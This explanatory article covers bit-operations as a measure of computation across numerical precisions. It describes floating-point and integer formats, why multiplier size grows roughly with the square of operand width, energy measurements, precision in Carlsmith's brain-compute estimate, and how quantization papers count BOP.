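# Bit-operations: comparing computation done at different numerical precisions

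## What does an operation count leave out?

A bit-operation is a unit of computation that takes into account how many binary digits, or bits, each number has. The more familiar unit is the floating-point operation (FLOP), which is one addition or multiplication. People usually rate computers by how many FLOPs they perform per second (FLOP/s). A FLOP count treats all additions and multiplications the same, but a circuit that multiplies two 32-bit numbers is many times larger than one that multiplies two 4-bit numbers, and uses many times the energy.

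Leaving out precision hardly mattered while most scientific computing ran at 32 or 64 bits. Chips for neural networks have since moved to 16, 8 and now 4 bits, so comparing operation counts now requires knowing how much computation each operation represents. Precision also matters for the older question of how much computing it takes to match the human brain. Many estimates are given in FLOP/s, but the brain's signals are noisy and much coarser than 32-bit numbers.

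### How a computer stores a number

A bit is a 0 or a 1, so b bits have 2^b possible patterns. A number format assigns a value to each pattern. The operand width, or bit-width, of an operation is the number of bits that represent each input number.

Values in an integer format are evenly spaced. An 8-bit integer (INT8) ranges from −128 to 127 in steps of one. To represent fractions, software multiplies a group of integers by a shared scale factor. With a scale of 1/32, the pattern 01100101 (101 in decimal) represents 101/32 = 3.15625, the closest value to π at this scale, and the range becomes −4 to just under 4.

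Floating-point formats are scientific notation in base 2. One bit gives the sign. A second field holds the exponent, which sets the size of the number, and a third holds the significand, its significant digits. In base 2 the leading digit of a non-zero number is always 1, so the format leaves it out and gains a bit: FP32, the ordinary 32-bit format, stores 23 fraction bits but has a 24-bit significand. Darvish Rouhani, Garegrat and colleagues (2023), in *OCP Microscaling Formats (MX) Specification*, an industry standard for small formats, give the rule for turning the fields back into a value:

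value = (−1)^S × 2^(E − bias) × (1 + M/2^m)

S, E and M are the values stored in the sign, exponent and fraction fields, m is the number of fraction bits, and the bias is a fixed offset that allows negative exponents. When E is zero, the leading 1 becomes a 0 and the exponent stays at its lowest value, so the format can represent zero and a few very small "subnormal" numbers.

FP32 stores π as 2^1 × 1.5708. The exponent field holds 128, which is the exponent, 1, plus a bias of 127, and the 23 fraction bits hold the .5708. The stored value is off by about one part in 36 million. BF16, a 16-bit format named after the research group Google Brain, is the first 16 bits of an FP32 number. FP8 refers to two 8-bit formats. E4M3 has four exponent bits and three fraction bits, and E5M2 has five and two. FP4 has two exponent bits and one fraction bit.

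| Format | π as sign, exponent, fraction | Value stored | Largest value | Smallest normal value | Largest gap between neighbours, relative to the value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FP32 | 0 10000000 10010010000111111011011 | 3.14159274 | 3.4 × 10^38 | 1.2 × 10^−38 | 1 part in 8.4 million |
| BF16 | 0 10000000 1001001 | 3.140625 | 3.4 × 10^38 | 1.2 × 10^−38 | 1/128 |
| FP8 (E4M3) | 0 1000 101 | 3.25 | 448 | 0.016 | 1/8 |
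| FP8 (E5M2) | 0 10000 10 | 3 | 57,344 | 0.00006 | 1/4 |
| FP4 (E2M1) | 0 10 1 | 3 | 6 | 1 | 1/2 |

Exponent bits determine a format's range and fraction bits determine its precision, so at a fixed width, more of one means less of the other. BF16 keeps the full range of FP32 but has only 8 significand bits, compared with FP32's 24. FP16, the older 16-bit format, has 11, according to *Taxonomy of Small Floating-Point Formats* (2025), a survey from UW PLSE, a programming-languages group at the University of Washington. FP16 is therefore more precise than BF16, but *Leveraging the bfloat16 Artificial Intelligence Datatype For Higher-Precision Computations* (2019) reports that its range is too narrow to train neural networks without extra measures.

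FP8 comes in two kinds because of the same trade-off. *FP8 Formats for Deep Learning* (2022) recommends E4M3 for the numbers a network uses when it runs and E5M2 for gradients, the correction signals used in training. Gradients vary much more in size.

Formats of the same width can therefore represent different numbers. INT8 came closer to π than either kind of FP8, but at the scale used for π, INT8 rounds 0.01 to zero, while E4M3 represents it as roughly 0.0098.

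FP4 is very coarse. Its only values are 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6, with either sign, so 5 is rounded to 4. It is usable because, in the standard that Darvish Rouhani and colleagues wrote, 32 neighbouring numbers share an 8-bit scale, a power of two that shifts the whole block into range. The scale adds a quarter of a bit to each number, so the format (MXFP4) takes 4.25 bits per number. *MXCode* (2026) puts Nvidia's variant, NVFP4, at 4.5 bits, because only 16 numbers share each scale. Nvidia's Blackwell and AMD's MI350X chips already multiply MXFP4 matrices natively, according to *CertiSum* (2026). The IEEE, the engineering body behind FP32, was still drafting its own standard for such small formats when Fitzgibbon, Wintersteiger and Sarnoff described it in *Novel Aspects of IEEE SA P3109 Arithmetic Formats for Machine Learning* (2026).

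### Operations, and what goes into one

A neural network's computation is mostly multiplication and addition. The network has a large set of fixed numbers, called weights, and passes changing numbers, called activations, from layer to layer. Each unit in a layer multiplies its incoming activations by its weights and adds up the products. Multiplying two numbers and adding the product to a running total is a multiply-accumulate (MAC), which usually counts as two FLOP.

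Multiplying two matrices of 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns takes a million such sums with a thousand products in each. That makes a billion MACs, or two billion FLOP. The figure is the same whether the entries are FP32 or FP4. (Strictly, arithmetic on integers is not floating-point at all, and chip makers quote it simply as operations, but the difficulty is identical.)

Quantization means representing a network's weights or activations with fewer bits. Suppose a block of weights contains 0.70, which is its largest, along with 0.20, −0.33 and 0.02. The standard's rule sets the scale by dividing 0.5, the largest power of two that does not exceed 0.70, by 4, the largest power of two in FP4. This gives a scale of 0.125. Dividing the weights by the scale gives 5.6, 1.6, −2.64 and 0.16. The nearest FP4 values are 6, 1.5, −3 and 0, and multiplying them by the scale gives 0.75, 0.1875, −0.375 and 0.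 The network now runs on these values instead of the originals. It performs the same number of operations as before, but each one uses fewer bits and gives a slightly wrong result.

Even "a 4-bit operation" is a simplification. The shared scales factor out of the sum, so the multipliers do handle 4-bit operands, but a 4-bit running total would be useless after a handful of additions. Chips therefore keep the total in a wider register, called the accumulator. The BF16 hardware in *Leveraging the bfloat16 Artificial Intelligence Datatype For Higher-Precision Computations* sums its products in FP32. The microscaling standard specifies an FP32 result for a long sum but lets the chip designer choose the precision used within it. When a data sheet gives a speed "in FP4", the label refers to the format of the inputs.

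### A brain's worth of FLOP/s

*How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020), by the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith, is the best-known recent attempt to answer that question in FLOP/s. He wrote it for the funder Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving). Carlsmith defines a FLOP as an arithmetic operation on a pair of floating-point numbers. He concludes that 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s is plausibly enough to do what the brain does, given the right software, and his best guess is that 10^15 is more likely than not to suffice. He claims only that a computer this fast could do the same tasks, and does not assume that neurons perform anything like a FLOP.

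Carlsmith gets most of the range by multiplying the number of synaptic events per second by the FLOP needed for each. The brain has 10^14 to 10^15 synapses, the junctions between neurons, and a spike (the electrical pulse by which a neuron signals) reaches each of them between 0.1 and 1 times per second on average. That makes 10^13 to 10^15 synaptic events per second. Carlsmith allows between 1 FLOP per event, enough to add the strength of the synapse to the receiving neuron's voltage, and 100 FLOP, which leaves room for more complicated chemistry. The result is 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s. He budgets separately for each neuron's decision whether to fire, allowing 100 to 1,000,000 FLOP/s for each of 10^11 neurons, depending on how detailed a model of the neuron one thinks necessary. This gives the same range. He estimates that learning also fits within it, and he rounds so heavily that adding the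 parts together doesn't change the range.

Carlsmith specifies the width of these operations for only part of his estimate. He calls 32 bits standard, cites estimates of synaptic precision well under 16 bits, and guesses that 8 would be adequate. On that basis he gives 10^13 to 10^15 "(8-bit) FLOP/s" for the simplest model of the synapses. He then says he will stop specifying the precision, and he gives none for the extra factor of 100 at the synapse, the firing decisions, or the final range.

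8 bits may not be enough for the upper end of his range. The most compute-intensive neuron model there, the Hodgkin–Huxley model, uses differential equations to track a neuron's voltage in steps of a tenth of a millisecond. A neuron at rest sits near −70 millivolts. The nearest values in E4M3 are −64 and −72, so rounding would erase a change of a tenth of a millivolt at every step, and the simulated voltage would never change. Rescaling the numbers would help, as would keeping the voltage in a wider register, though some of the operations would then no longer be 8-bit. The 10^17 FLOP/s budgeted for such models therefore probably consists of wider operations than the 10^13 FLOP/s at the bottom of the range.

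Older estimates show how much this can affect the result. Carlsmith quotes Robert Freitas, who in 1996 estimated that the brain handles about 10^14 bits per second, one for each synaptic event. Freitas then divided by 64, the number of bits in a word on the supercomputers of the day, to get "about one teraflop", or 10^12 FLOP/s. Carlsmith also quotes Nick Bostrom, who in 1998 assumed that each signal carries 5 bits and counted every bit as an operation. A synaptic event therefore counts as 1/64 of an operation for Freitas and five operations for Bostrom, a 320-fold difference that doesn't come from any disagreement about neurons.

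Hardware speeds can also be given without a format. Carlsmith compares his range with a V100, an Nvidia chip from 2017, at about 10^14 FLOP/s, and does not say in which format. A modern AI chip has a separate peak speed for each format it supports, and the peaks rise as the formats get narrower. A hypothetical chip might reach 10^14 FLOP/s in FP32, 10^15 in FP8 and 2 × 10^15 in FP4. Measured against the figure of 10^15 FLOP/s for the brain, it could correctly be called a tenth of a brain, one brain or two brains, depending on the format.

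The factor of twenty from mismatched units is small compared with a range that already spans four orders of magnitude. But the range reflects ignorance about the brain, whereas the mismatch shifts both ends of the range in the same direction, and better neuroscience would not remove it.

### Three ways of counting

In an **unweighted count**, the usual kind, every operation counts as one, whatever its width. Carlsmith's final range and the peak speed on a data sheet are both unweighted counts.

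**Linear weighting** multiplies the number of operations by the operand width, so an 8-bit operation counts as 8 and a 32-bit operation as 32. It is a natural choice for measuring how many bits a machine has to store and move.

**Quadratic weighting** multiplies the number of multiplications by the product of the two operands' bit widths. Its unit is the bit-operation (BOP), and multiplying a b-bit number by a c-bit number takes about b × c of them. The two widths can differ, which is useful because quantized networks often use different widths for weights and activations. Multiplying a 4-bit weight by an 8-bit activation, for example, takes 32 BOP.

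| One multiplication of two | Unweighted | Linear | Quadratic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32-bit numbers | 1 | 32 | 1,024 |
| 16-bit numbers | 1 | 16 | 256 |
| 8-bit numbers | 1 | 8 | 64 |
| 4-bit numbers | 1 | 4 | 16 |

Reducing precision from 32 bits to 4 thus leaves an unweighted count unchanged, but cuts a linearly weighted count by a factor of 8 and a quadratically weighted count by a factor of 64. Carlsmith's 10^15 FLOP/s would come to 6.4 × 10^16 BOP per second if they were all 8-bit multiplications, and about 10^18 if they were all 32-bit multiplications.

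## Why does a multiplier grow with roughly the square of its operand width?

Multiplying two numbers by hand means multiplying every digit of one by every digit of the other. Two four-digit numbers give 16 small products, and two eight-digit numbers give 64. Chips multiply in much the same way, with a separate piece of circuitry for each small product, so doubling the width of both numbers takes about four times the circuitry. Real multipliers follow this rule fairly closely. Floating-point formats complicate the rule, because only part of a floating-point number goes through the multiplier.

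### Long multiplication in binary

This is 11 × 13 in binary:

```
        1011    (11)
      × 1101    (13)
      ------
        1011    1011 × 1
       0000     1011 × 0
      1011      1011 × 1
     1011       1011 × 1
    --------
    10001111    (143)
```

Each row is a copy of 1011 if the corresponding digit of 1101 is 1, and all zeros if it is 0. The circuit needs only one AND gate for each digit of a row, since an AND gate outputs 1 only when both of its inputs are 1. Four rows of four digits therefore take 16 AND gates. Engineers call the rows, and the bits in them, partial products.

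The last step is to add up the columns. The fourth column from the right contains three 1s, which add up to 3, or 11 in binary, so we write down 1 and carry 1. A full adder is a component that performs this step. It takes three bits and outputs their total as a two-digit binary number, with one digit for the column and one to carry. A half adder does the same for two bits.

Adding the rows one after another takes three additions with four adders each. Four of these 12 adders only ever receive two bits, so they can be half adders. The other eight are full adders. Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, use this layout to estimate how little energy an ordinary silicon chip could need per operation. They count 6 transistors for each AND gate, 28 for each full adder and 12 for each half adder, which gives 96 + 224 + 48 = 368 transistors. They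 then round down to 300, since a circuit designed as a whole usually needs somewhat fewer parts.

The same count works for any width. A full adder takes in three bits and puts out two, so each one reduces the number of bits still to be added by one. A half adder doesn't reduce it at all. Two n-bit numbers produce n² partial-product bits and the answer has 2n bits, so the circuit needs n² − 2n full adders, in whatever order it adds the rows. The row-by-row layout also uses n half adders, and the total is:

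transistors = 6n² + 28(n² − 2n) + 12n = 34n² − 44n

This comes to 368 transistors for 4 bits, 1,824 for 8, 8,000 for 16 and 33,408 for 32. If the count grew exactly with the square of the width, each doubling would multiply it by 4. Going from 4 bits to 8 multiplies it by 5.0, because half adders use few transistors and make up a larger share of a narrow multiplier. Going from 16 to 32 multiplies it by 4.2.

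*Implementation of a 8-bit Wallace Tree Multiplier* (Biswas and Jin, 2025) describes a design laid out at Purdue University. It has 64 AND gates, as expected, and 2,362 transistors in all. Most of the excess over 1,824 transistors comes from its full adders, which have 34 transistors each instead of 28.

Their design adds the rows with a Wallace tree, a 1964 arrangement that takes the rows three at a time and reduces each three to two, working on all the columns at once. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey on Approximate Multiplier Designs for Energy Efficiency*, explain that each step cuts the number of rows by a factor of about 1.5, until two are left for an ordinary addition. The tree gives the answer sooner than adding the rows one by one, but it still needs about n² full adders because each adder removes only one bit.

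If the operands have different widths, b and c, the multiplier produces b × c partial-product bits. The bit-operation count for a multiplication is based on this number.

### Addition grows linearly

Adding two n-bit numbers takes a half adder for the rightmost column and a full adder for each of the other n − 1 columns. With the same transistor counts as before, that makes 28n − 16 transistors. From 4 to 32 bits, the adder grows about 9-fold, from 96 transistors to 880, while the multiplier grows 91-fold.

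An adder this simple is slow because a carry may have to pass through every column. Faster adders need more transistors. Biswas and Jin considered using one for the last step of their multiplier and estimated that it would more than double that step's transistor count. In *Energy Efficiency and AI Hardware*, Dally (2023), chief scientist at the chip maker Nvidia, uses a linear rule for the energy of addition, about one femtojoule (a thousandth of a trillionth of a joule) per bit. His slides summarise the benefits of smaller numbers as more efficient data movement and "math cheaper" squared.

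A neural network does about one addition for every multiplication. At 32 bits the multiplier is 38 times the size of the adder, so the adder accounts for little of their combined size. At 4 bits the multiplier is less than four times the size of the adder, and an accumulator wider than the operands would lower that ratio further.

### Floating point multiplies only the significands

To multiply two floating-point numbers, a chip combines the signs with a single gate, adds the exponents, and multiplies the significands. Both stored exponents include the bias, so the chip subtracts it once from their sum. If the product of the significands is 2 or more, the chip shifts it one place to the right and adds 1 to the exponent, a step called normalization.

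For example, the FP8 format E4M3 represents 2.75 as 2^1 × 1.375 and 6.5 as 2^2 × 1.625. In binary the significands are 1.011 and 1.101, so multiplying them is the same as multiplying 11 by 13, apart from the position of the point. The result is 10.001111, or 2.234375, and the exponents add up to 3. Normalizing gives 2^4 × 1.1171875, which is 17.875, the exact product. A chip would normally add it to a wider accumulator. Storing it in E4M3 would round it to 18.

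An E4M3 multiplication therefore needs only a 4 × 4 multiplier with 16 AND gates, whereas INT8 needs an 8 × 8 multiplier with 64. A format's size in memory is a poor guide to the size of its multiplier. The table compares each format's width in memory with the width of its significand, including the leading 1 that is not stored. The last column applies the transistor formula above to the significands.

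| Format | Storage width | Squared | Significand width | Squared | Transistors to multiply significands |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FP32 | 32 | 1,024 | 24 | 576 | 18,528 |
| FP16 | 16 | 256 | 11 | 121 | 3,630 |
| BF16 | 16 | 256 | 8 | 64 | 1,824 |
| FP8 (E4M3) | 8 | 64 | 4 | 16 | 368 |
| FP8 (E5M2) | 8 | 64 | 3 | 9 | 174 |
| FP4 (E2M1) | 4 | 16 | 2 | 4 | 48 |

Judging by the square of storage width, a BF16 multiplier should be a quarter of the size of an FP32 multiplier and the same size as an FP16 one. Judging by the square of significand width, it should be a ninth of the size of the FP32 multiplier and about half the size of the FP16 one. Google Cloud, whose AI chips use BF16, reports that its BF16 multipliers are an eighth of the size of an FP32 multiplier and about half the size of a typical FP16 one, so significand width is the better guide. BF16 also needs the same 8 × 8 multiplier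 as INT8, although the squared storage widths suggest one four times as large.

At the bottom of the table, the significand's width is no longer a good guide to the multiplier's size either. In FP32, adding two 8-bit exponents takes 208 transistors, about 1% of the number needed to multiply the significands. In FP4, adding two 2-bit exponents takes 40 transistors and multiplying the significands takes 48. The squares in the table imply that an FP4 multiplier is 1/144 the size of an FP32 one, but they leave out the exponent adder, which is nearly half of even this minimal FP4 circuit.

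Floating-point addition also needs circuitry that integer addition doesn't, to align the numbers before adding them and to normalize and round the result afterward. To add 18 (2^4 × 1.125) and 3 (2^1 × 1.5), the chip shifts the second significand three places to the right, which makes it 0.1875. It then adds the significands to get 1.3125, and 2^4 × 1.3125 is 21. The shifts can be much larger in a long sum. FP16's normal exponents range from −14 to 15, so the exponents of two FP16 products can differ by as much as 58.

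### What measurements show

The most widely quoted energy figures come from a 2014 paper by Mark Horowitz, an electrical engineer at Stanford. They are for 45-nanometre (nm) chips, and *Quantized Neural Networks* (2016) describes them as rough. *A Construction Kit for Efficient Low Power Neural Network Accelerator Designs* (2021), a survey of ways to save energy in AI chips, reproduces them along with the area and power of a separate set of 45 nm integer circuits.

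The last column below gives the exponent k for which growth proportional to width^k matches the increase from 8 to 32 bits. k is 1 for linear growth and 2 for quadratic growth. A picojoule (pJ) is a trillionth of a joule.

| Integer circuit, 45 nm | 8-bit | 16-bit | 32-bit | Exponent k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplication, energy (Horowitz) | 0.2 pJ | – | 3.1 pJ | 1.98 |
| Multiplier, area | 1,038 μm² | 4,209 μm² | 15,126 μm² | 1.93 |
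| Multiplier, power | 2.8 mW | 10.8 mW | 34.0 mW | 1.79 |
| Addition, energy (Horowitz) | 0.03 pJ | – | 0.1 pJ | 0.87 |
| Adder, area | 212 μm² | 322 μm² | 1,117 μm² | 1.20 |
| Adder, power | 0.8 mW | 2.2 mW | 4.8 mW | 1.34 |

The multipliers are all close to quadratic and the adders are much closer to linear. The second decimal place of the exponents means little, because Horowitz gives the 8-bit multiplication energy to only one digit. The true figure could be anything from 0.15 to 0.25 pJ, and the exponent anything from 1.8 to 2.2. Power figures are comparable with energy figures only if all the circuits ran at the same clock speed. Absolute values also depend on the design and the inputs. Biswas and Jin's 8-bit multiplier, also at 45 nm, uses about 0.6 pJ in the worst case, three times Horowitz's figure.

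There is a good reason to expect energy to grow a little more slowly than the square. Much of a chip's energy goes into switching wires between 0 and 1. Spingarn Eliezer, Banner and colleagues (2022), in *Energy awareness in low precision neural networks*, simulated multipliers on random inputs and counted how many bits flipped. For two b-bit numbers the average was:

bit flips per multiplication = 0.5b² + b

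The squared term comes from the adders inside the multiplier, and the linear term comes from the inputs, where half of the 2b bits change each time. Going from 8 to 32 bits raises the total from 40 to 544, an exponent of 1.88. Going from 4 to 8 bits raises it from 12 to 40, an exponent of 1.74, which is lower because the linear term makes up more of the total at narrow widths.

Spingarn Eliezer and colleagues checked the formula against a detailed simulation of circuits on a modern 5 nm process, at widths from 2 to 8 bits. It fitted well but slightly underestimated the wider multipliers, so the true exponent is probably a bit closer to 2. Bit flips account for only part of a multiplier's power. In the simulation, 41% to 50% came from leakage, the current that passes through transistors even when nothing switches. Leakage increases with the number of transistors, so it should also grow roughly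 with the square of the width.

Designers can make multipliers smaller without changing their quadratic growth. The most common technique is Booth encoding, which uses subtraction to save rows. Multiplying by 15, or 1111 in binary, normally takes four rows, but 15x is also 16x − x, which takes two. The usual hardware version halves the number of rows for any input, so the multiplier's size still grows with n².

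Lowering the voltage can reduce the energy of narrow arithmetic by even more than the square rule predicts. The energy of a bit flip is proportional to the square of the supply voltage, but transistors switch more slowly at lower voltages. Carries travel a shorter distance in a narrow multiplication, so the chip can lower the voltage and still finish on time. *A Construction Kit for Efficient Low Power Neural Network Accelerator Designs* cites a simulated 16-bit multiplier in which the longest path was 40% shorter when it handled 8-bit numbers. Its energy fell by a factor of 11.7, compared with the factor of 4 expected from the square rule. This corresponds to an exponent of 3.5 instead of 2, but much of the difference comes from the lower voltage.

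A narrow number saves much less power in a wide multiplier that makes no such adjustment. In the 5 nm simulation, Spingarn Eliezer and colleagues fed an 8 × 8 multiplier one full-width input and one input restricted to values from −8 to 7, which fit into 4 bits. The multiplier used as much power as it did with two full-width inputs. Computers write small negative numbers with 1s in all the unused upper positions, so those bits flip whenever the sign changes. With positive numbers only, the multiplier used 95% as much power. The b × c rule therefore applies to circuits built for those widths, and running 4-bit weights through an 8-bit multiplier saves almost no power in the multiplier itself.

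### Floating-point energies

Horowitz's floating-point figures are further from the rule:

| Energy at 45 nm | FP16 | FP32 | Exponent by storage width | Exponent by significand width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplication | 1.1 pJ | 3.7 pJ | 1.75 | 1.55 |
| Addition | 0.4 pJ | 0.9 pJ | 1.17 | 1.04 |

An FP32 multiplication uses more energy than a 32-bit integer multiplication (3.7 pJ against 3.1), although its significands have only 24 bits. Interpolating between Horowitz's integer figures suggests that a 24-bit integer multiplication would take about 1.8 pJ, and an 11-bit one, the width of FP16 significands, about 0.4 pJ. If so, about half of the energy of an FP32 multiplication, and about two thirds for FP16, goes to handling exponents, normalizing, rounding, and perhaps a faster design that uses more energy. This overhead grows more slowly than the square of the width, which is why both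 scaling exponents for multiplication are below 2.

The overhead is even larger for addition, where an FP32 operation uses nine times the energy of a 32-bit integer one. An FP32 addition uses a quarter of the energy of an FP32 multiplication, whereas a 32-bit integer addition uses about a thirtieth of the energy of a 32-bit integer multiplication. Counting only multiplications therefore leaves out a smaller share of the energy for wide integers than for floating point.

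Narrow integers have a similar problem, because of the accumulator. For a b-bit MAC with a B-bit accumulator, Spingarn Eliezer and colleagues find that adding the product to the total causes another 0.5B + 2b bit flips. With a 32-bit accumulator, the totals are:

| Operand width | Flips in multiplier | Flips in accumulation | Total per MAC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 144 | 48 | 192 |
| 8-bit | 40 | 32 | 72 |
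| 4-bit | 12 | 24 | 36 |
| 2-bit | 4 | 20 | 24 |

Going from 8 bits to 4 cuts the partial-product bits by a factor of four but only halves the total flips per MAC. Going below 4 bits saves even less. Sixteen flips per MAC remain as the operands narrow, because all the upper bits going into the accumulator flip whenever a product changes sign. Sign changes also cause the wasted power in the 8 × 8 multiplier. Spingarn Eliezer and colleagues avoid this by summing the positive and negative terms separately and subtracting once at the end, which brings the 4-bit MAC down from 36 flips to 24, only half of them in the multiplier.

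### Faster ways to multiply

Long multiplication is not the most efficient method for very large numbers. In 1960 the Russian mathematician Anatoly Karatsuba found one that needs fewer steps. Split each number into an upper and a lower half, so that x = x₁·2^(n/2) + x₀, and likewise for y. The product is then:

xy = x₁y₁·2^n + (x₁y₀ + x₀y₁)·2^(n/2) + x₀y₀

This takes four multiplications of half the width, which is no improvement on long multiplication. Karatsuba noticed that the middle bracket equals (x₁ + x₀)(y₁ + y₀) − x₁y₁ − x₀y₀. The last two products are already available, so three multiplications are enough. For 11 × 13, 11 splits into 2 and 3, and 13 into 3 and 1. The three products are 2 × 3 = 6, 3 × 1 = 3 and 5 × 4 = 20. The middle term is 20 − 6 − 3 = 11, and 6 × 16 + 11 × 4 + 3 = 143. Splitting the halves repeatedly in the same way makes the number of steps grow as n^1.585.

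Karatsuba's method saves a multiplication but needs extra additions and subtractions. For two 8-bit numbers, it uses two 4 × 4 multipliers, a 5 × 5 multiplier (the sums of the halves can have five bits), two 4-bit adders, two 10-bit subtractors and a 12-bit adder to combine the results. Counting a subtractor as an adder, the formulas above give about 2,400 transistors, a third more than the 1,824 for long multiplication. At 16 bits, the two methods need almost the same number of transistors. Karatsuba's method needs about 8% fewer at 24 bits, the width of an FP32 significand, and about 13% fewer at 32 bits.

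The method therefore makes the circuit larger for 8-bit integers and for the significands of FP16 and narrower formats. For FP32 it might save a little area, but it would take longer, since the multiplier has to wait for the first additions and the subtractions have to wait for the multiplier. Ho and colleagues also treat long multiplication as optimal at small widths, so they assume quadratic scaling.

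In 2019 David Harvey and Joris van der Hoeven proved that multiplying two n-digit numbers takes at most on the order of n log n steps, which most specialists think is the best possible. This has no bearing on chips, because their proof uses the new method only for numbers with more digits than there are atoms in the observable universe.

Counting steps also ignores the space that wires take up. Richard Brent and H. T. Kung showed in 1981 that, for any chip that multiplies n-bit numbers, the area A and the time T must satisfy

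A × T² ≥ constant × n²

Such limits come from imagining a line that divides the chip in two. The digits of the product depend on digits from both sides, so on the order of n bits must cross the line. A chip of area A has room for about √A wires across the line, and these can carry about √A × T bits in time T. So √A × T must be at least proportional to n, and squaring both sides shows that A × T² must be at least proportional to n².

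The bound allows a chip to trade area for time. It could keep a single row of n adders and use it n times, once for each row of the long multiplication. Its area would then grow only linearly with n, but the time per multiplication would also grow linearly. Area times time, which determines how many multiplications per second fit on a given chip, would still grow quadratically. In theory it could grow more slowly. The area must be at least proportional to n to hold the numbers, and combining this with the bound shows that area times time must grow at least as fast as n^1.5.

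AI chips usually have less freedom than that, because their multipliers accept new operands in every clock cycle. About n bits must then cross the line in each cycle, so for large enough n, the area has to grow at least as fast as n² whatever the method. At the widths in actual use, the area grows with the square because of the adders, not the wires. The 32-bit multiplier in the 45 nm table is about 120 micrometres across, which is enough for several hundred wires side by side, and it needs only a few dozen.

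## How do quantization researchers count bit-operations?

Researchers can calculate a quantized network's bit-operations from its layout, without designing a chip. But they disagree on whether additions count, and many leave parts of a network at 32 bits. These choices can change the count more than tenfold.

### The original formula

*UNIQ* (Baskin, Schwartz and colleagues, 2018), a paper on quantizing networks that recognize objects in photographs, introduced the formula that later papers build on. These networks consist mostly of convolutional layers. A convolutional layer slides small grids of weights, called filters, across an image and computes a sum at each position. The image's channels are red, green and blue in the first layer and learned features in later ones. A filter that covers k × k pixels in n channels has nk² weights, so each sum takes nk² MACs.

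If the activations have b_a bits and the weights have b_w, the multiplication in each MAC takes b_a × b_w BOP. An adder's size grows linearly with its width, so Baskin and colleagues count the addition as one BOP for each bit of the accumulator. The accumulator has to be wide enough for the largest possible total. One product can have b_a + b_w bits, and adding up nk² products can make the total nk² times as large, which takes another log₂(nk²) bits. This gives:

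BOP per MAC = b_a·b_w + b_a + b_w + log₂(nk²)

For example, a layer with 3 × 3 filters and 64 input channels adds up 576 products at a time. With unsigned 4-bit numbers, the largest product is 15 × 15 = 225 and the largest total is 129,600, a 17-bit number. The formula gives 4 + 4 + log₂(576), or about 17.2 bits. Multiplying takes 16 BOP and adding takes 17, so a MAC takes 33.

| Operand widths | Multiplication | Addition | BOP per MAC | Addition's share |
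|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 × 32 | 1,024 | 73 | 1,097 | 7% |
| 16 × 16 | 256 | 41 | 297 | 14% |
| 8 × 8 | 64 | 25 | 89 | 28% |
| 4 × 4 | 16 | 17 | 33 | 52% |
| 2 × 2 | 4 | 13 | 17 | 77% |
| 1 × 1 | 1 | 11 | 12 | 92% |

Going from 32 bits to 8 cuts the total by a factor of 12, and going from 4 bits to 1 cuts it by a factor of 2.7. A purely quadratic rule would give 16 in both cases. The last term, 9.2 BOP in this layer, depends only on how many products the layer adds up, so narrower operands don't reduce it.

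The count for a whole layer is the BOP per MAC times the number of MACs. If the layer has 64 filters and applies each at 56 × 56 positions, it performs 116 million MACs. Those MACs take 127 billion BOP at 32 bits and 3.8 billion at 4 bits.

Baskin and colleagues also count memory access. They assume that the chip fetches each weight from external memory once, and they count each bit fetched as one BOP. This hardly affects their totals. ResNet-18, a standard 18-layer image network, has 11.7 million weights, so at 32 bits, memory accounts for 0.37 billion of 1,920 billion BOP. Memory's share is small because the network uses each weight about 150 times per image on average. The share would be larger in a layer that uses each weight only once. With 4-bit weights, 8-bit activations and 4,096 products per sum, such a layer needs 56 BOP for each MAC and 4 for each fetch, so memory makes up 7% of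 the total. Baskin and colleagues give no measurements to support counting one BOP per bit fetched.

### What the first layer does to a count

Baskin and colleagues used the formula to compare their quantization method, UNIQ, with others on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. These were some of their results for ResNet-18 in 2018:

| Method | Weight bits | Activation bits | Billion BOP | Accuracy |
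|---|---|---|---|---|
| No quantization | 32 | 32 | 1,920 | 69.6% |
| Apprentice | 4 | 8 | 220 | 70.4% |
| Apprentice | 2 | 8 | 183 | 67.6% |
| UNIQ | 5 | 8 | 113 | 68.0% |
| UNIQ | 4 | 8 | 93.2 | 67.0% |
| XNOR-Net | 1 | 1 | 19.9 | 51.2% |

With 4-bit weights and 8-bit activations, UNIQ cut the BOP count by a factor of 21 and lost 2.6 percentage points of accuracy. Apprentice, another method, has the same nominal bit widths but more than twice as many BOP. Baskin and colleagues explain that UNIQ quantizes every layer, while most methods leave the first and last unquantized.

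The first layer accounts for 123 billion of the 127 billion BOP that separate the two methods. In ResNet-18, this layer applies 64 filters of 7 × 7 pixels in three channels at 112 × 112 positions. That makes 118 million MACs, about 7% of the network's total. They take 129 billion BOP at 32 bits but only 6 billion with 4-bit weights and 8-bit activations. Nearly 60% of Apprentice's BOP come from this layer. Apprentice's wide layers may also help explain why it was more accurate.

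UNIQ counts 32 BOP for a multiplication, which is the figure for an ordinary multiplier. But an ordinary multiplier would give wrong products if it received UNIQ's 4-bit codes, because the codes stand for 16 unevenly spaced values. Baskin and colleagues assume that the hardware would look up the products in a table instead, and they concede that this is harder to build. If both weights and activations are unevenly spaced, the table needs 16 × 256 = 4,096 entries.

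### Leaving out the additions

Many later papers count only b_a × b_w for each MAC. *Bayesian Bits* (van Baalen, Louizos and colleagues, 2020) starts from the UNIQ formula but drops the terms for addition, because chips commonly use the same accumulator width regardless of operand width.

That is a good reason to count addition as a constant number of BOP, but not as zero. If adding into a 32-bit accumulator took one BOP per accumulator bit, a MAC would take 96 BOP at 8 × 8 bits and 48 at 4 × 4. Halving the width would then halve the count, whereas the bare product falls by a factor of four. The bit-flip counts by Spingarn Eliezer and colleagues also halve.

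Zhang, Zhang and Lew (2021), in *PokeBNN*, offer a better argument for the same convention. They call their metric arithmetic computation effort (ACE) and define it as:

ACE = sum over all pairs of widths (i, j) of n_ij × i × j

Here n_ij is the number of MACs that combine an i-bit number with a j-bit number. The argument relies on each full adder removing one bit. A MAC takes in i × j partial-product bits and the old total, and outputs only the new total. If the total keeps its width, the circuit has to remove i × j bits, which takes i × j full adders for the multiplication and addition together. On this view, i × j already includes the addition, and the UNIQ formula counts part of it twice.

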